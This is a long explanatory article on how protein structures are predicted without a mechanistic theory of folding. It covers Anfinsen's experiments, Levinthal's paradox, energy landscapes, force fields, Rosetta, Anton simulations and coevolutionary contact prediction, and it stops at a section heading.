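# Protein structure prediction without a mechanistic theory of folding

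## What protein folding is, and the three questions asked about it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell joins end to end in the order that a gene specifies. Proteins carry out many of the functions of living things, such as digesting food, contracting muscles and sensing light. Most work only once the chain has folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. Folding is the physical process by which the loose chain takes on that shape, whereas structure prediction means working out the final shape from the order of the amino acids. Since 2020 neural networks, above all DeepMind's AlphaFold, have predicted the shapes of most proteins well without a theory that derives those shapes from physics. Biochemists have used "the protein folding problem" to mean three separate questions, so whether these networks have solved it depends on which question is meant.

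### From chain to native structure

Cells use twenty kinds of amino acid. All share the atoms that form the chain's backbone, and each kind has its own side chain, a cluster of atoms that sticks out from the backbone. Some side chains are hydrophobic, meaning they are oily and don't mix with water. Others do mix with water, and several carry an electric charge. Biochemists call each amino acid in a chain a residue and write a protein's sequence as a string of letters, one per residue.

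In water, the chain tends to crumple up with its oily side chains on the inside. *AI and the problems of protein folding*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, compares this to a soap droplet made from a single molecule. The post adds that this cannot fully explain folding, because a great many crumpled shapes would have an oily middle, while a well-folded protein has just one shape. Within that shape, the backbone forms two regular patterns. In an alpha helix, it winds like a spring, and hydrogen bonds (weak attractions between a hydrogen atom and, usually, an oxygen) tie each turn to the next. In a beta strand, it runs nearly straight, and hydrogen bonds hold several strands side by side in a sheet. Loops connect the helices and strands.

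The native structure is the three-dimensional shape that a protein normally settles into under working conditions. Christian Anfinsen's refolding experiments, around 1960, provided the main evidence that a protein's sequence alone can determine this shape. Not every protein has a native structure. According to Soft Machines, around 30% of proteins in human cells are disordered, and another 20% contain substantial disordered stretches.

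A convenient specimen is HP35, a 35-residue piece of the chicken protein villin and one of the smallest natural protein fragments that folds on its own. Cellmer, Buscaglia and colleagues (2011), in *Making connections between ultrafast protein folding kinetics and molecular dynamics simulations*, give its sequence in full: LSDEDFKAVFGMTRSAFANLPLWKQQNLKKEKGLF. Residues 3–10, 14–19 and 22–32 form three helices, which pack around a core of three phenylalanines, the oily residues that the letter F stands for. (The fourth F, at the very end, points out into the water.)

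### Three questions with one name

The biophysicists Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2008), in *The Protein Folding Problem*, separate the questions like this:

- Structure: what shape does a given sequence take?
- Stability: what balance of forces between atoms makes that shape the favoured one?
- Mechanism: by what route does the chain get there, and how does it get there so fast?

For HP35, an answer to the structure question is a list of each atom's coordinates. X-ray crystallographers have determined these coordinates at a resolution of 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, or about the width of a hydrogen atom). The list does not include energies or times.

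Answering the stability question means adding up the energies that favor and oppose folding. Chemists measure stability as the free-energy difference between the folded and unfolded states, in kilocalories per mole. Dill and colleagues estimate that this difference is usually only 5–10 kcal/mol and that a single backbone hydrogen bond contributes around 1–4 kcal/mol or more, so the difference is equivalent to a handful of such bonds. They conclude that no type of force is small enough to leave out, though they think the tendency of oily side chains to escape from water does most to make one protein's fold differ from another's.

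HP35's margin is thinner still. Kubelka, Chiu and colleagues (2006), in *Sub-microsecond Protein Folding*, made a version with valine instead of alanine at position 18 and measured how often it folds and unfolds at 300 K (27 °C): about 230,000 times a second for folding, 3,800 for unfolding. At equilibrium there are therefore some 60 folded molecules for each unfolded one. The standard formula turns that ratio into an energy:

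ΔG = RT × ln(folding rate / unfolding rate) ≈ 0.596 × ln(60) ≈ 2.4 kcal/mol

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The swap had cost the protein about 0.6 kcal/mol, so the ordinary form must stand at roughly 3. Other swaps fill in other entries. Two lysines, at positions 24 and 29, carry positive charges that sit partly buried and near other positive charges. When Kubelka and colleagues replaced each with norleucine, which is lysine without the charged end, the protein gained about 0.5 kcal/mol each time. They think the cause is electrostatic, but say that a realistic calculation is still needed to settle it. So the accounts are incomplete even for a protein this small and this well studied.

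Answering the mechanism question requires a timed sequence of events. HP35 folds in 4.3 microseconds at 300 K, and the version with both norleucines folds in about 0.7. By comparison, the median for the simple folders in one database is about 5 milliseconds, according to *How fast can a protein fold?* on the research-group blog BLOPIG. To measure times as short as HP35's, experimenters heat the solution by several degrees with a ten-nanosecond laser pulse, which makes some molecules unfold. The tryptophan residue at position 23 glows more brightly in an unfolded chain, so experimenters can work out the folding rate from how long the glow takes to level off. Several simulation groups objected that the glow might reflect only changes close to the tryptophan. Cellmer and colleagues then checked the double-norleucine version with an independent signal, which changes only when the tryptophan touches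 the far end of an unfolded chain. The two sets of folding times differed by about 20% on average.

The route is harder to see, and the detail comes from simulation. Nagel, Sartore and Stock (2023), in *Towards a Benchmark for Markov State Models*, analysed a simulated run of 300 microseconds in which the double-norleucine version, at 360 K, folded 33 times. They sorted the shapes in the run into twelve states and estimated how often the protein passes from one state to another. In their model, the unfolded chain first collapses, within 150 nanoseconds, into compact shapes in which at least the contacts joining helices 2 and 3 have formed. (A contact is a pair of residues that lie close together in the folded structure; Nagel and colleagues use a limit of 4.5 ångströms between their nearest atoms, while others often use 8.) The chain takes about 1.7 microseconds to leave these half-ordered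 shapes. Most of the remaining contacts then form together within nanoseconds, followed by a final adjustment of up to 100 nanoseconds. This sequence of steps is an example of a mechanism, although the simulated protein takes 1.8 microseconds to fold and the real one takes 0.7.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The crystal structures of HP35 with one norleucine and with two differ by only 0.08 ångströms, yet their stabilities differ by half a kilocalorie. In *Probing protein structures in solution*, Cho, Schotte and colleagues (2026) heated HP35 and GB3, a protein with one helix packed against a four-stranded sheet. The two proteins look nothing alike, yet both unfold near 70 °C. Structure does not determine the folding route either. Proteins G and L, both from bacterial surfaces, have almost the same fold, but *Exploring the Sequence-based Prediction of Folding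 Initiation Sites in Proteins* summarises extensive experiments and simulations in which they reach it by different mechanisms, with protein L reaching a native-like shape sooner.

### How researchers score a predicted structure

Anyone can check an answer to the structure question against a large public archive of measured structures, which is an advantage over the other two questions. The archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), is free and holds structures determined by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopy of frozen samples. By late 2022 it held almost 200,000 structures, which several thousand structural biologists had produced over about sixty years. Researchers use it both to test structure predictions and as the main training material for networks such as AlphaFold. The archive is biased, however, because most entries come from crystals. Cho and colleagues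 point out that crystal packing can favour some shapes and hides much of the movement that proteins undergo in solution.

Developers can overestimate a prediction method if they test it on structures they have already seen. John Moult started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent this. Every two years the organisers collect sequences whose structures experimenters are about to solve or have not yet released. Competing groups submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the experimental results. In the early rounds, groups had roughly three to five weeks for each target. The first round had 35 groups and 24 targets. By 2006 there were over 200 groups and more than 100 targets, and the better programs often predicted the structures of small proteins to within 2–6 ångströms.

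To compare a prediction with an experimental structure, assessors lay one on top of the other and measure how far each residue is from where it should be. The plain average of those distances is a poor score (so is the related root-mean-square deviation, which weights large errors more heavily), because one badly placed tail can spoil the figure for an otherwise excellent model. CASP's main score, GDT_TS, counts residues instead. It takes the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions and averages the four percentages. Suppose a prediction of HP35 places 14 of the 35 residues within 1 ångström, 21 within 2, 28 within 4 and all 35 within 8. Then

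GDT_TS = (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70

on a scale where 100 means that every residue is within 1 ångström.

The other common measure, TM-score, which Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick introduced in 2004, replaces the four cut-offs with a smooth penalty:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the number of residues in the experimental structure, dᵢ is the error at residue i, and the sum runs over all the residues that the prediction and the experiment share. The score is the highest value over all ways of overlaying the two structures. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, a residue off by d₀ contributes a half, and one far away contributes almost nothing. To keep scores for short and long proteins comparable, d₀ grows with the length of the protein. It equals 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8, which is about 3.7 ångströms for 100 residues and 6.4 for 300. The score lies between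 0 and 1, and structural biologists usually take anything above 0.5 to mean that the two structures share the same overall fold.

Neither score measures energies or folding routes. For stability, the closest thing to a set of correct answers is laboratory data. *Accurate predictions of protein mutational effects*, for example, tests against measurements of nearly every possible single substitution in a 56-residue domain of protein G. There is less to test predictions of mechanism against. In 2023, Nagel and colleagues were still arguing that the field needed to agree on benchmark problems, and they offered HP35 as a candidate.

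### Folds and folding

Many researchers once expected to answer the mechanism question first. Dill and colleagues recount the idea that understanding how proteins fold could lead to fast programs for predicting what they fold into. Instead, successful prediction came first. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, a PNAS opinion article by 24 protein scientists, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) accept that deep learning predicts folds, the finished shapes, at or near atomic resolution, but deny that it predicts folding, the process that produces them. A network trained on the PDB draws on patterns from proteins that have already folded, so its training data don't show the physical process that organised them. They compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film and learning how it ends but not why.

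Folding@home also distinguishes structure prediction from the folding mechanism in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance*, and credits AlphaFold with progress on the first only. (Folding@home simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, so it has a stake in the second.) Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* and extend it to stability. They gave AlphaFold sequences of a protein G domain with up to eight substitutions at once, each of which can wreck the protein by itself in the laboratory, and AlphaFold still predicted native-like structures. Most of the disagreement over whether AlphaFold solved protein folding is about what to call the achievement. A Soft Machines post, for example, calls structure prediction "definitively solved" but lists the physical folding process among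 the remaining problems.

Chen and colleagues treat pattern recognition as a step toward theory, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion were a step toward Newton's. They may be right, but Kepler left three short laws that Newton could work from, whereas AlphaFold's regularities are spread across tens of millions of parameters, and nobody has yet reduced them to anything so compact.

### Prediction, explanation and interpretability

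To predict something is to state it correctly before seeing it, by any method. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what each does, and how together they produce the result, so that anyone who has the explanation can work out what would follow from changing a part. A person has explanatory understanding when they grasp an explanation well enough to answer new questions with it. Chen and colleagues describe the aim of scientific understanding as a compact model, preferably with both physical meaning and predictive power.

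Predicting a protein's folding time accurately does not establish how it folds, as work on the protein HP35 shows. Kubelka and colleagues describe an early simulation that gave a folding time of 5 microseconds, close to the measured 4.3. The simulators proposed that folding took this long because the phenylalanine at the end of the chain had to come free of a misfolded clump. If that were right, replacing this residue should have changed the folding rate. Kubelka's group had replaced it with alanine, and neither the rate nor the stability changed, so the proposed mechanism failed this test.

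The same gap concerns people who study artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs fit the examples, so no programmer writes the rules the network ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers can read every weight, just as a chemist can list every atom in HP35, but neither list comes close to an explanation. One possible shortcut is to train a second model to predict what the first will do, without explaining the mechanism. Protein science took a similar shortcut, and years of heavy use have shown what prediction delivered and where it fell short. AlphaFold is itself a neural network, so it gave biologists a program to explain as well as a molecule. When its second version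 appeared, *Has the protein folding problem been solved?* in Chemistry World called its path from sequence to structure a black box.

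## Predicting structure from physics

An unfolded protein in a test tube can reach its native structure without help. This gave physicists and chemists good reason to think they could compute the structure from the sequence and the forces between atoms. They learned a good deal about why proteins fold, but calculations from physics alone have worked only for small proteins. The most successful prediction programs relied heavily on structures that experimenters had already solved.

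### Anfinsen's refolding experiments

Anfinsen's best-known test protein was ribonuclease, a cow enzyme of 124 residues that cuts up RNA. Eight of the residues are cysteines, whose sulphur atoms can join in pairs to form four disulfide bonds between distant parts of the chain. Eight cysteines can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, but only one occurs in the working enzyme. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1972), Anfinsen described how his group broke all four bonds and unfolded the chain, which recovered the correct pairing once they restored normal conditions.

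Anfinsen's group found stronger evidence in a second experiment. They let the bonds re-form while the chain was still in concentrated urea, which keeps proteins unfolded. This "scrambled" mixture contained many or all of the 105 pairings and had about 1% of the normal activity, roughly as expected if one molecule in 105 had paired correctly by chance. The group then removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, which lets disulfide bonds break and re-form. Over some hours the mixture turned into a product they could not distinguish from native ribonuclease. No template or cellular machinery was present, so the information must have come from the chain itself.

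By 1962, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*, Anfinsen had arrived at what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis. It states that a protein in its normal surroundings takes the shape that gives the protein and solution together the lowest Gibbs free energy. Free energy combines the energy of a state with its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements the state includes. At constant temperature and pressure, spontaneous changes lower the free energy. If the hypothesis is right, structure prediction is a minimisation problem, solved by writing down the free energy of every shape and finding the lowest. Anfinsen closed the lecture by saying that such prediction was starting to look realistic.

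The hypothesis has exceptions, and Anfinsen described one. His group found an enzyme in cells that shuffles a protein's disulfide bonds at random until the protein reaches its most stable form, but the enzyme scrambled the bonds in insulin. Cells make insulin as a single longer chain and cut out a segment after the bonds have formed, and the two remaining pieces would not refold into the same shape by themselves. The lowest-energy rule therefore applies to the chain that originally folded, which isn't always the functional protein.

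### Levinthal's calculation

Knowing that a minimum exists does not help much if nobody can find it. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal raised this problem in a 1969 talk, which survives as a listener's notes. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, put the number of possible shapes for a protein of 150 residues at 10³⁰⁰. The usual textbook version is more modest. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, take a chain of 101 amino acids, which has 100 connecting bonds, and allow each bond three states:

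3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes

At 10¹³ shapes a second, or about 3 × 10²⁰ a year, a complete search would take

5 × 10⁴⁷ / 3 × 10²⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ years

The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, and proteins fold in seconds or less.

Levinthal's argument shows that proteins do not fold by trying every shape, and that a computer cannot predict their structures that way either. He also suspected that the native structure might not be the one with the lowest free energy, but the argument does not show this. He thought that local stretches of chain quickly form stable interactions that guide the rest, and that the final structure need only be stable enough to survive. His evidence was a bacterial enzyme whose folding and stability depended differently on temperature. It refolded best at 37 °C but, once folded, withstood 90 °C. A mutant refolded only below 37 °C and then also withstood 90 °C. But Levinthal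 also reported that the slow step was two finished chains joining, so this is weak evidence about how a single chain folds.

The calculation depends on the assumption that every shape is equally likely at every moment. The same reasoning would prove that crystals cannot form, as Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues (1995) point out in *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*. Zwanzig and colleagues worked out how much difference a small bias makes. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect and flips independently of the others. There are two incorrect states for each correct one, and an incorrect state costs extra energy U. Then

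K = 2 × e^(−U/kT)

time to reach the fully correct chain ≈ (1 + K)ᴺ / (N × k₀)

K is the ratio of incorrect to correct bonds at equilibrium, N is the number of bonds, and k₀ is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong. kT is the typical thermal energy, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. With no penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is Levinthal's 3¹⁰⁰. With a penalty of 2kT per incorrect bond, about 1.2 kcal/mol, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Zwanzig and colleagues assume that each incorrect bond corrects itself at a rate of a billion times a second, which makes k₀ about 2.7 × 10⁸ per second. The search then takes about 0.9 seconds, so the penalty removes the paradox.

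The model has two limits that matter for prediction. First, its bonds keep flipping back. At a penalty of 2kT, the whole chain is correct only one 25-billionth of the time, whereas a real protein stays folded most of the time because its parts hold one another in place. Second, applying the penalty requires knowing which state of each bond is correct, and a predictor doesn't know that at the start. Zwanzig and colleagues wanted to dispose of the paradox and said they did not expect the model to be of direct use in folding theory.

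### Funnels and frustration

Energy landscape theory, which Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes began in the 1980s, offers a possible explanation for such a bias. The theory assigns an energy to every shape the chain can take, averaged over the motions of the surrounding water. *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels* (Dill and Chan, 1997) describes the result as terrain in which each point is a shape, similar shapes lie close together, and height represents energy. Levinthal's assumption corresponds to flat ground with a single hole. If energy instead tends to fall as the chain comes to resemble its native shape, the terrain narrows like a funnel as it descends, because there are many open shapes with high energy, fewer compact ones with lower energy, and one at the bottom. Dill and Chan compare folding molecules to skiers scattered over a mountainside, who all reach the same valley by different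 runs without having to explore the whole mountain.

Most chains would have no such funnel, because the attractions within them conflict. Physicists call this frustration, a term from the study of magnets. Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes (2013), in *Frustration in Biomolecules*, illustrate it with three atomic magnets at the corners of a triangle, where each pair has lower energy when its members point in opposite directions. If one points up and the next down, the third must match one of them, so at least one pair is always in its high-energy state. In a protein, conflicts arise because the residues are joined in a chain. When two oily residues far apart in the sequence come together, they drag their neighbours along, and those neighbours may be badly matched. A random sequence has such conflicts throughout, so many unrelated shapes have almost the same low energy. Each shape is at the bottom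 of its own small funnel, and the chain gets stuck in one after another.

The theory's central claim is that natural proteins are exceptions among amino-acid sequences. According to the principle of minimal frustration, evolution has kept sequences whose interactions mostly agree with one another in the native structure. This structure therefore has much lower energy than unrelated alternatives, and the energy slope toward it is steeper than the bumps along the way. Bryngelson and colleagues report that random and designed sequences usually had several folded structures rather than one in experiments, which fits the claim. The principle also answers an objection from computer science. Mathematicians have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an exponential growth in computing time on the hardest cases. Natural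 proteins need not be among those cases, and probably aren't if evolution selected for reliable folding.

There is some disagreement about whether the funnel resolves Levinthal's paradox. A 2021 review, *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, credits it with doing so. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, object that proteins fold even at the temperature where the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. At that point the energy gained by folding only just pays for the entropy lost, so there is no overall downhill slope. What sets the folding time is the height of the barrier in between. In their account, folding starts from a nucleus, a small region that is already native-like while the rest of the chain stays loose. The cost lies at the surface of this region, and surface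 grows more slowly than volume, as the number of residues L raised to the power 2/3. *Life in Phases* gives the resulting limits:

folding time ≈ 10 nanoseconds × e^(0.5 × L^⅔) for simple folds

folding time ≈ 10 nanoseconds × e^(1.5 × L^⅔) for the most complicated ones

For a protein of 100 residues, the limits on folding time are about half a millisecond and 12 days. For HP35 they are 2 microseconds and a tenth of a second. Its measured folding time of 4.3 microseconds is near the fast limit, as expected for a protein with three short helices, although the limits strictly apply at a protein's melting temperature and this measurement was made at 27 °C. Only two constants in the formula come from experiment. The disagreement over funnels is also smaller than it sounds, since Ivankov and Finkelstein describe their own solution as a special kind of funnel.

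### Why the theory did not yield structures

Landscape theory implies that a natural sequence has a funnel, but it does not identify which shape lies at the bottom. Finding that shape requires calculating the energies for the particular sequence. The calculated landscape must closely resemble the real one, because errors in the energies add bumps and false valleys to the funnel. Bryngelson and colleagues pointed out that simulated annealing, a search method that starts hot and cools slowly, can succeed only if the calculated landscape is close enough to the real one.

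The usual source of the energies is a force field, a formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. It adds up terms for stretched and twisted bonds, for electrical attraction and repulsion, and for how tightly atoms can pack. Developers set its many constants by fitting quantum-mechanical calculations and measurements on small molecules. The fit is approximate, and proteins leave little room for error. Rose (2021), in *Protein folding*, puts the stability of a typical protein at 5–15 kcal/mol. At the low end, and at room temperature, the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules is

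K = e^(ΔG/RT) = e^(5/0.593) ≈ 4,600

If a force field underestimates the stability by 5 kcal/mol, the ratio drops to 1 and the simulated protein spends half its time unfolded. In a chain of 100 residues, an error of 0.05 kcal/mol per residue is enough, if the errors all have the same sign. Rose estimates that a single hydrogen-bonding group left without a partner destabilizes a protein by about 5 kcal/mol, so mishandling one such group could produce an error as large as the protein's entire stability. The stability is so small because folding replaces one large set of interactions with another. *Calculation of Protein Folding Thermodynamics Using Molecular Dynamics Simulations* describes this as a massive cancellation, and adds that experiments can't easily measure the individual terms.

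Lindorff-Larsen, Maragakis and colleagues (2012) showed the effects of these errors in *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data*. They tested eight force fields, some of which differed only in the constants for a few bond rotations. Two described already folded proteins about equally well, but one made helices much too stable and the other made them not stable enough. In a harder test, the researchers started from unfolded chains of the double-norleucine version of HP35, which is all helix, and a WW domain, which has three beta strands. Six force fields folded HP35, five folded the WW domain, and four folded both. Each simulation ran for about ten times the protein's real folding time at its melting temperature, so a perfect force field should have produced roughly five foldings and five unfoldings. The best result was four of each for HP35 and one of each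 for the WW domain.

Force fields had improved steadily by then and have improved since, but they still have trouble with melting. *Multiscale Neural Network Potential with Anisotropic Message Passing* (2026) suggests that this trouble may be inherent in force fields that give each atom a fixed electric charge.

### Rosetta's use of known structures

The program Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, got further by avoiding much of the physics. It starts from the observation that a short stretch of sequence tends to take one of a few local shapes, and that the Protein Data Bank already contains examples of most of them. For each window of three or nine residues in the target, Rosetta collects fragments of solved structures with similar sequences. It then picks a window at random, bends the chain there to match one of the fragments, and scores the new shape.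 It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Thousands of these steps produce one candidate structure. Rosetta repeats the run thousands of times, looks for shapes that turn up often or score well, and refines the best with side chains in place.

Fragment assembly greatly reduces the search because the program never considers local shapes that real proteins avoid. It can still produce a previously unseen overall fold, since the fragments come from unrelated proteins and can combine in new ways. But the method depends heavily on known structures in the databank, which supply both the fragments and part of the scoring. That part favors pairs of residues at distances that are common in solved proteins. Other scoring terms, such as those for packing and hydrogen bonds, have a more physical basis.

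The best groups in CASP relied on the databank even more. Noé, De Fabritiis and Clementi (2019) write in *Machine learning for protein folding and dynamics* that these groups usually used threading, then optimised the result with a program like Rosetta. Threading matches parts of the target sequence to solved structures that can serve as templates, then stitches the parts together. Rose says Rosetta is rooted in pattern recognition, as are the later methods based on evolutionary data and neural networks, and notes that none of them rests on a statistical theory of folding.

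That verdict is fair to Rosetta but a little unfair to the theorists. Ferreiro and colleagues point out that landscape theory did lead to useful prediction programs. If evolution has removed most of the conflicts from natural proteins, the contacts in solved structures should mostly be favourable, and researchers can estimate the strength of each kind of contact by studying many structures together. The theory justified learning an energy function from data, but researchers still needed the data.

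### Folding proteins on Anton

A molecular dynamics simulation models the physics directly. It calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. One run that Rose described used steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond), so simulating one millisecond took 4 × 10¹¹ steps. D. E. Shaw Research built a supercomputer, Anton, solely for these simulations. John Jumper, who later led the work on AlphaFold 2, co-wrote an early report on Anton's results, *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010).

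Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, used Anton to fold 12 protein domains of 10 to 80 residues. They used the same force field for all 12 and simulated every molecule of the surrounding water. Individual runs lasted between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. Over about 8 milliseconds of total simulated time, the proteins folded or unfolded more than 400 times. For eight of the 12, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms root-mean-square deviation of the experimental structure.

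These simulations are the best evidence that known physics, without a template from a similar protein, is enough to produce a native structure. They were not blind predictions, however, because the team chose proteins that they knew to fold fast and whose structures, or close relatives' structures, were already available. One of their first choices, the Engrailed homeodomain, did not stay folded in simulation, so they replaced it with a different homeodomain. The three proteins with the largest errors were all three-helix bundles, which the team thought might point to a remaining fault in the force field, though differences in temperature could also explain some of the mismatch.

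Anton's simulations were also short compared with typical folding times. Simple folders take a median of 5 milliseconds to fold, so the full 8 milliseconds of simulation would have covered fewer than two average folding times for one protein at that median. In 2023, *Calculation of Protein Folding Thermodynamics* still reported that simulating folding in explicit water was feasible only for small, fast-folding proteins.

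A correct final structure does not guarantee that the simulated route was right. Rose relays a criticism by Tobin Sosnick and colleagues that the unfolded chains in the Anton runs had too many internal hydrogen bonds compared with experiment. Rose also examined a separate 1-millisecond simulation from the same company, of a small protein called BPTI. In the last thousand snapshots, usually between 5 and 25 residues had hydrogen-bonding groups with no partner, which is implausible if each unpartnered group destabilizes the protein by around 5 kcal/mol. The protein still kept its overall fold. Simulations can evidently reach the right shape even when some of their energies are wrong.

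### Contact order and other successes

Physical theory did better at explaining how fast proteins fold. In 1998 Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker compared folding rates across a set of small, unrelated proteins with a quantity they called contact order:

relative contact order = average separation along the chain between residues in contact / chain length

In a protein of 60 residues, contacts that are on average 6 positions apart give a contact order of 0.10, and contacts 18 positions apart give 0.30. Proteins with low contact order folded faster. Neither chain length on its own nor stability had a significant effect. A plausible physical reason is that joining two distant residues closes a large loop, which takes away more of the chain's freedom than closing a small one. The lack of a length effect doesn't necessarily contradict the formula in *Life in Phases*, because its limits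 for a chain of 100 residues differ by a factor of about two billion, depending on how complicated the fold is. Among small proteins, differences between folds could easily outweigh differences in length.

The Anton runs help to explain why contact order works despite being so crude. Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues picked out the shapes from which a chain was equally likely to fold or unfold. On average these already had 85% of the contact order of the native structure, so the chain has to lose the entropy of closing most of its long loops before it can finish folding. Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, analysed published simulations of this kind and found that contacts absent from the native structure were irrelevant to the folding mechanism in most cases. This supports the simplified models theorists had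 long built, in which only native contacts attract. Minimal frustration suggests that such models should work, and the simulations had no such rule built in.

However, contact order and the native-contact models both take the folded structure as an input, so they can help explain how a protein folds only once its structure is known.

### Whether a theory of folding exists

Scientists who study protein folding disagree about whether they have a theory of it. In 2011 Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues wrote that there were many theories and no consensus on which, if any, was correct. A 2025 review, *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine*, calls energy landscape theory the major advance in our understanding of proteins. Dill and Chan thought the theory showed that Levinthal's paradox was a misunderstanding of how physical systems reach stable states.

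Rose, by contrast, thinks that the backbone, which is the same in every protein, influences folding more than the side chains do. As a chain becomes compact, any shape that leaves backbone hydrogen bonds unsatisfied is too unstable to persist. Only helices and strands can satisfy all of these bonds over long stretches, so a protein domain has at most about 10,000 possible folds, and the side chains merely select one. On this account, frustration hardly matters. But Rose's own survey of 110 very precise crystal structures found that 9.2% of residues had backbone groups with no hydrogen-bond partner. He attributes this to the methods that crystallographers use to refine structures. He may be right, but his hypothesis can be correct only if these data are wrong.

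Theories of folding exist, but none starts from one particular sequence and derives its structure by steps a person could follow. Landscape theory gives a general reason why folding is possible and quick and why most random chains fail to fold, and the nucleation account gives rough folding times. The weakness of landscape theory is that it is permissive. In the Anton runs, nine of the eleven proteins whose routes the team could analyse folded by essentially one route, while the other two each had clearly different routes. Bryngelson and colleagues had said that either outcome could occur, depending on the statistics of the landscape, so neither result could have counted against the theory. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997) call it a statistical description, which seems right. Similarly, the theory of crystallisation explains why a cooling liquid forms crystals but does not predict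 which crystal a new compound will form. To derive a structure from a particular sequence, someone still has to measure the energies of the protein's contacts, compute them accurately, or learn them from other proteins.

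## Finding contacts in the evolutionary record

Biologists can work out which residues of a protein touch by comparing its sequence with those of related proteins, without measuring or calculating any energies. Proteins with a common ancestor can differ in more than 70 or 80% of their amino acids and still have very similar structures, as Cocco, Feinauer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences*. Natural selection removes most changes that would spoil the structure, so the changes that remain carry information about it.

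Suppose two residues touch in the folded protein, and a mutation replaces one with a residue that fits badly. The protein becomes less stable, so a second mutation that restores the fit is an advantage. Over many generations the two positions tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009) give an example in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*. In a family of bacterial proteins that work in pairs, position 86 of one copy touches positions 106 and 108 of the other. In the protein MicA, position 86 is a negatively charged glutamate, which bonds to a positively charged arginine at 108 and a serine at 106. In its relative PhoP, position 86 is a tryptophan, and the residue at 106 is a histidine, whose flat ring stacks against the tryptophan's.

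### Lining up related sequences

Researchers look for such patterns by building a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the shared structure. Each cell holds one of 21 symbols, which are the 20 amino acids and a gap for positions the protein lacks. A column shows which residues the family tolerates at one position, and a pair of columns shows which combinations it tolerates at two.

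The simplest approach is to look for pairs of columns that vary together. A common measure is mutual information:

MI(i, j) = Σ f_ij(A, B) × ln [ f_ij(A, B) / (f_i(A) × f_j(B)) ]

Here f_i(A) is the fraction of sequences with residue A at position i, and f_ij(A, B) is the fraction with A at position i and B at position j. The sum runs over all combinations of A and B. The result is zero if the two columns vary independently and positive otherwise.

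By the early 1990s, researchers were trying to predict contacts from correlated changes, with poor results. *Ancestral Reconstruction* describes an early study of 67 protein families, which found a significant but weak tendency for coevolving residues to be close together. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that the accuracy of such predictions stayed low for many years.

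### Why correlation misleads

The main problem is that correlations between some pairs of positions produce correlations between others. Suppose that at each of three positions, the residue is oily in half of the sequences and water-loving in the other half. Positions 1 and 2 touch, as do positions 2 and 3, and touching residues are the same type in 90% of sequences. The correlation between touching positions is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

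Positions 1 and 3 do not touch, and neither affects the other except through position 2. They still match whenever both of them match position 2, or neither does:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

so their correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If a real contact elsewhere in the protein had a correlation of 0.5, a ranking by correlation would place the false contact above it.

The solution is to put all the correlations into a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, and calculate its inverse. For three positions, the entry of the inverse for positions 1 and 3 is

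(r₁₂ × r₂₃ − r₁₃) / D = (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.64) / 0.13 = 0

where r₁₂ is the correlation between positions 1 and 2, and so on, and D is the determinant of the matrix. The calculation subtracts the correlation that position 2 can account for, and nothing is left.

| Positions | Touching? | Correlation | Entry in the inverse matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 0.80 | −2.22 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | 0.80 | −2.22 |
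| 1 and 3 | no | 0.64 | 0 |

Real proteins have many such chains of contacts, and their effects add up. Weigt and colleagues point out that two positions can become strongly correlated through many weak links, without a strong direct coupling anywhere.

### The Potts model

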